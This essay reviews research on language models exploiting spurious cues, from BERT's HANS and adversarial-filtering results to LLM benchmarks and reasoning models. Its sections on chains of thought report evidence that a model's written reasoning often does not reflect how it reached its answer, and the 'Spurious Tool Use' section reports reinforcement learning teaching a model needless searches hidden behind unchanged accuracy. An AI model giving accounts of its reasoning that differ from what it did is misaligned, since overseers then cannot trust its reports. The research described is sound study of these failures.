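Pavlus leaves out the most encouraging part of the study. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MNLI's training examples, an increase of about 8%, and trained BERT again. The retrained model scored 100%, after rounding, in all six categories of the table. Its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT might simply have memorised the 30 templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the templates and testing BERT on those. The results were uneven:

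- On swaps of subject and object, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, although BERT had seen no swaps in the new examples.
- On misleading sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't imply that they did, it rose from 8% to 84%.
- On passives where the implication holds, it fell from 100% to 0%. BERT no longer accepted that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors".

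The only passive sentences in the new training examples were ones where the implication fails, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another by learning that passive sentences never imply the second sentence. Results were also mixed on a separate set of sentences about comparisons. Where the heuristic gives the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

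McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. An earlier study had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. So BERT probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, but it had not learned from MNLI how to use that information for inference. The quick repair supports this explanation, which also fits both Linzen's worry about tricks and Bowman's belief that BERT had learned something substantial about language. The network's design still plays some part, since an older network that works from grammatical trees did slightly better than BERT on the subsequence pairs.

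### Adversarial filtering

McCoy and colleagues could write corrective examples because they had already guessed the heuristics. Yejin Choi's remedy, adversarial filtering, doesn't require anyone to know the heuristics in advance.

Her group's first version replaced answers rather than deleting questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) asked which of four endings best continues a video caption. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a program kept replacing those that simple classifiers could spot. People scored 88% and existing systems scored less than 60%, but BERT reached 86% within months.

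The version Pavlus describes, which deletes questions, comes from Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*. They had crowdworkers write pairs of nearly identical sentences, each with a blank that one of two names or nouns fills, in the style of GLUE's Winograd sentences. They then filtered the 53,000 valid questions as follows:

1. They used 6,000 questions to fine-tune RoBERTa, and then discarded those questions.
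2. They ran the remaining 47,000 through RoBERTa, which turned each one into a list of numbers.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from these numbers, using 10,000 questions chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. They did this 64 times.
4. They gave each question a score, which was the share of correct answers among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
5. They deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 75%.
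6. They went back to step 3 and repeated the process until fewer than 500 questions qualified for deletion.

The deletions left 12,282 questions. The idea is that a linear classifier is too simple to reason, so if it can find the answer, the numbers it is given must contain a giveaway. One deleted sentence describes a monkey that loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A classifier can match the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved.

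This may not be a spurious cue, since knowing that a monkey plays with exciting things and ignores dull ones is arguably the common sense the question is supposed to test. The numbers also come from RoBERTa, so they reflect whatever RoBERTa has already inferred about the sentence. The filter can't distinguish a question with a giveaway from one that RoBERTa answers easily for good reasons.

Deleting questions can also upset the balance between paired sentences, which the mirrored argument questions preserve. About a third of the remaining WinoGrande questions no longer had their paired question. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), simple word associations still give away many of the answers.

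Choi told Pavlus that filtering can reduce BERT's performance significantly while human performance "does not drop so much". Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues later tested this on SNLI, an older inference dataset, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.3% to 57.0% and people's from 88.1% to 77.8%. Choi's description is fair, although a ten-point drop for people is not small. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove some genuinely easy questions.

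They also trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on the misleading half of HANS. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 46% on the subsequence pairs and from 22% to 39% on the constituent pairs. Filtering had made RoBERTa rely less on two of Linzen's heuristics, even though no one had written those heuristics into the program.

One objection is that a test filtered with a particular network may merely penalise that network. Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, compared 18 networks on filtered test sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Nearly every network ranked lower on sets filtered with the same pretrained network. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may come from doubtful answers.

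But stronger filters generally lowered the scores of all the networks, not just those used as filters. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a harder successor to SWAG, used BERT as the filter, and BERT still beat every other system tested, with 47.3% against 95.6% for people. The SNLI results allow a fairer comparison, because Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the data with an older network that isn't related to BERT. BERT's accuracy then fell by about 17 points instead of 34, so the choice of filter accounts for a good part of the larger drop, but people's accuracy fell by only about 6 points.

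## Does the article's doubt still apply to large language models?

Some of the article's doubt still applies to large language models (LLMs), which are very large networks pretrained on text that perform many tasks from written instructions, without separate training for each. The part that depended on fine-tuning mostly doesn't apply, and the newer evidence of shortcuts is milder than the evidence against BERT. The 2019 article never used the phrase "large language model", as Pavlus points out in a 2025 oral history for Quanta Magazine, for which he interviewed 19 language researchers, including Bowman, Linzen, Choi and Rogers.

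Bowman used to check the results that research groups submitted to his leaderboard, and he noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. The usual assumption was that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs, but he came to think that scale mattered most. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, planned to give it logic questions and show his colleagues that it was a "party trick" that relied on memorised text. After trying repeatedly, he had to admit that it was much more than that. This is an anecdote, not an experiment, but it is somewhat more convincing because Potts expected the opposite result.

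Choi was impressed by GPT-3 too, although she found much of its common sense unreliable. In late 2023 she reported that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, did very badly with three- or four-digit numbers. Someone who has learned long multiplication can apply it to longer numbers, if slowly, so a sharp drop suggests the models had learned something narrower than the method. Rogers denies that anybody has solved language. She considered making another benchmark after GPT-3 appeared, but decided that testing a company's private model was "product testing for free".

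Two of these researchers now have ties to companies that build LLMs. Bowman works at Anthropic, and Linzen has posts at both New York University and Google. Linzen told Pavlus that it is confusing to pretend a conversation is scientific when some participants have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion. In Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), Pavlus calls this one of his favorite quotes and adds that Linzen likes LLMs.

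### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that scale could never produce understanding. They imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and studies the messages. Eventually it can write convincing replies, but it has never been on land and doesn't know what the words refer to. It gives itself away when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text likewise learns the form of language but has no way to learn meaning from it.

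Searle's argument applies to any program, whatever its training. Bender and Koller object to what is missing from the training data, so their argument doesn't directly cover the many recent models that also learn from images.

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, answered with a paper-length blog post. He let Bender correct a draft, but says that between the lines he was "eviscerating" her argument. One weak point is the inference that the octopus knows nothing about land because it has never seen it. The octopus has only the messages between two islands, whereas an LLM trains on an enormous amount of text by people who have seen bears and handled sticks, which contains a lot of information about both. People also learn a lot about places they have only read about. Bender and Koller can reply that such readers have already connected many other words to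 things in the world, while a text-only model has connected none.

Whether meaning requires at least some of those connections is a philosophical question, and better answers from LLMs won't settle it. But the story's prediction that a system without them will eventually fail at practical requests looks less likely to be right than it did in 2020.

### Instructions instead of fine-tuning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 without changing its parameters, by giving it a written instruction and usually between zero and 100 worked examples. One reason they gave for avoiding fine-tuning was that a large network fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can easily pick up spurious correlations, and they cited both of the 2019 experiments that Pavlus described. OpenAI's researchers had therefore accepted much of the criticism of BERT and used it to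 argue for a different method.

This weakens Rogers's 2019 objection that a fine-tuned network models a dataset and not the language. A model that hasn't trained on a test's labelled examples can't have learned from them that the warrant with "not" is usually right. Brown and colleagues admit one exception, a cue that is common throughout the pretraining text.

The pretraining text may also contain the test itself. Brown and colleagues looked for such overlap and found little effect on most datasets, but they marked or withheld a few results that it might have inflated. Outsiders usually can't run this check. R. Thomas McCoy, who led the HANS study, told Pavlus that researchers ought to study systems whose training data they can inspect, but that most of the field doesn't.

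### HANS and the argument test today

The two 2019 tests would be an obvious way to find out whether LLMs share BERT's faults, but there seems to be no good published HANS score for the leading models of 2026, and no recent score on the mirrored version of the argument test.

BERT still has the problem when researchers train it in the ordinary way. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts automatically, reports that the smaller BERT scores 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap is misleading. A bigger network may not solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on MNLI, did about as well on HANS as the far smaller RoBERTa. This fits McCoy's view that the training data was the main cause. However, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*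 (2023) reports that a fine-tuned network with 11 billion parameters scored 99% on the word-overlap part of HANS. That would be impressive if the score includes the misleading pairs, but BERT already scored 95% on the others.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six LLMs on HANS without fine-tuning them. The models were from Mistral, a French company, and Meta's Llama 3.1 series, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They did poorly with only an instruction and much better after one worked example, but examples beyond the first three or four added little. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they may have done poorly partly because they didn't grasp the task. The examples could have made the task clear, but they could also have hinted at how HANS works, like a much smaller version of the retraining that fixed BERT. Memorised test items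 are unlikely to explain the better scores, since Madaan and colleagues pretrained two similar models and found almost no trace of HANS in the text they had used.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports how several LLMs scored on the original argument test without fine-tuning. The scores below are macro-F1, which is close to accuracy when there are two equally common answers.

| Model | Instruction only | Four examples | Told to reason step by step |
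|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Mistral, 22 billion | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |

Llama's 0.908 is about level with the 90.9% that people with extensive training in argument scored, and far above BERT's 77%. The scores in the last column collapse mostly because the models failed to give a usable answer, not because they misunderstood the arguments. Qwen3 often ran out of space before answering, so Ajjour and colleagues assigned it an answer at random, and Llama sometimes ignored the required format.

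These models hadn't trained on the test's own training questions, so the cues in those questions are a much less likely explanation for their high scores. But an LLM could take a different shortcut. In the Google question, the right warrant (other search engines don't redirect to Google) is true, so a model that has learned this could choose it without following the argument. A model using this shortcut would fail the mirrored question, where the right warrant is false. High scores on the original test are therefore encouraging but can't replace a result on the mirrored one. The original has also been public since 2018, so its questions may have entered the pretraining text.

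### What a chain of thought shows

Pavlus came back to the question in July 2026 with Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay whose title nearly repeats that of the HANS paper. It is about reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a chain of thought, or intermediate text, before they answer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made three points to him:

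- Reasoning models work, in the sense that they answer more accurately than ordinary LLMs.
- The text of the chain doesn't necessarily reflect what is happening inside the model.
- Much of the text isn't even useful, and researchers can remove it.

Pavlus gives evidence for the last two. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable chain. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps that some openly available models wrote had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

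These are good reasons not to treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model found its answer, but they aren't evidence that the model relies on spurious cues. A model might reach its answer by a sound method that differs from the one it writes down, just as a chess player can find a good move and explain it badly.

Kambhampati goes further and suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the model has absorbed many examples of written reasoning, and its chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. The words needn't make sense as long as they make a good continuation more likely. This would explain why dots can help, and why the models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can identify successful attempts during training.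 But Kambhampati calls the idea a working hypothesis, and it is hard to say what result would count against it, because approximate retrieval can combine pieces in new ways.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Pavlus that a 2025 Apple study, which found that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, was wrong. He blames the collapse on a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious interest in the answer, and he suggested revisiting the results without offering new ones. Still, everyone Pavlus spoke to accepted that failures in older or smaller models may not carry over to the latest ones. Bubeck addressed only the Apple study, and didn't explain why nonsense can replace a chain of thought.

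Pavlus's view is roughly what it was in 2019, but he has less confidence in the words used to describe what the models do. He borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who complained in 1976 that calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what the programmer has to prove. Pavlus will keep using "reasoning" the way people use "horsepower" for a car, without meaning it literally. He finds Kambhampati's account plausible but doesn't consider the question settled.

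### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

Mitchell's own group tested directly for shortcuts. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 puzzles made of colored grids, covering 16 simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models had to state their rule as well as draw the grid, and the researchers judged whether the stated rule was the one the designers had intended, a different one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

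OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with only about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver has to return the color in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the rarest color codes, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest. It got the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary labels, so the rule would soon fail on other puzzles of the same type.

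This is the closest parallel in newer models to the 2019 experiments, and it shows a smaller problem. BERT did no better than guessing once the cues it relied on stopped working, whereas o3 gave the intended rule for most of its correct answers.

The comparison between the models' 27% and people's 7% is also less clear than it appears. People saw pictures, while the models received grids of numbers, so the models could use patterns that no person could see. For about 19% of the correct grids that people produced, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those grids had come from shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. The rule a model stated may also not be the one it used, although it matched the grid the model drew in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

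When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how much they understood. The most accurate model, o3, solved 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. It had often understood the change and then failed to draw it. Beger and colleagues didn't test newer models or use the highest reasoning settings.

In a follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested openly available 2026 models without having to trust the rules the models stated. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. A solver that has found the rule and applies it carefully should get all ten right. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. On the 70% where it got some but not all right, it had either found a rule that worked only some of the time or made mistakes in applying a good one, and we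 can't tell which from the scores.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles calling for the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, tended to produce similar numbers inside the model, even when the grids looked different. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's numbers were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation. Chance would give 50%. So the model represents something more abstract than the layout of the grid, although nobody has shown that it uses this to find its answers.

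Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast with Mitchell, returns to the Clever Hans warning. Mitchell wants researchers to test AI with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who, like AI, can't be relied on to explain themselves.

### Learning the wrong reason to search

Spurious cues can affect what a model does as well as what it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small LLM on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which didn't. They put an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model based only on its final answer.

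The researchers then put the tag on school mathematics questions. The model searched the web at a rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases (83.0% and 84.4%), so anyone who looked only at the answers would have missed the problem.

This experiment clearly shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a spurious cue, but the conditions favored that result. The tag appeared on all the factual questions and none of the others. With a different cue, the effect disappeared when only 70% of the marked training questions were paired with searching. As with BERT and HANS, the problem was easy to fix once researchers knew what to look for. Yang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each search was necessary and reduced the reward when it wasn't, which brought needless searches down to 0.2%.

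Their most worrying finding is that the model formed the false association only with a tool it had learned to use well. Tags on the mathematics problems, where training brought little improvement, had hardly any effect. Niven and Kao had noticed something similar with BERT. If this holds for larger models, better performance alone won't eliminate shortcuts.

### A proof has no answer key

The best evidence against the article's doubt comes from mathematics. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Bubeck, the model did this through its own chain of thought, without proof-checking software.

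BERT could score well on the argument test because the wording of the two options gave away the official answer. A model that solves an open problem can't have relied on such a cue or memorised the solution from its training text, because nobody had found a solution before. It also can't reach a long valid proof by guessing between two options. Mathematicians can check each step themselves, so they don't need to trust the model's account of how it found the proof. This rules out one form of the 2019 objection, at least for this result, and is hard to reconcile with any version of "approximate retrieval" that means little more than looking things up.

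The proof doesn't show how the model works, though. Kambhampati can say that the model retrieved and combined pieces of existing mathematics until they fit, and some mathematicians might describe their own work in a similar way. OpenAI hasn't published the raw chain of thought, only a summary that two people rewrote with the help of another model, and even the full text wouldn't settle Mitchell's second point.

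Success in mathematics is also weak evidence that a model is reliable elsewhere. The same model could solve an open problem and still respond to an irrelevant tag in an ordinary request, where nobody checks each step. Mitchell told Pavlus that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, even in fields where they can't verify the results.

The philosophical objections also survive. Bender and Koller can point out that a proof is unusually close to pure form, because a program can check one without information about what its symbols refer to. Searle's man could pass a correct proof of the unit distance problem under the door without knowing that it was about points.
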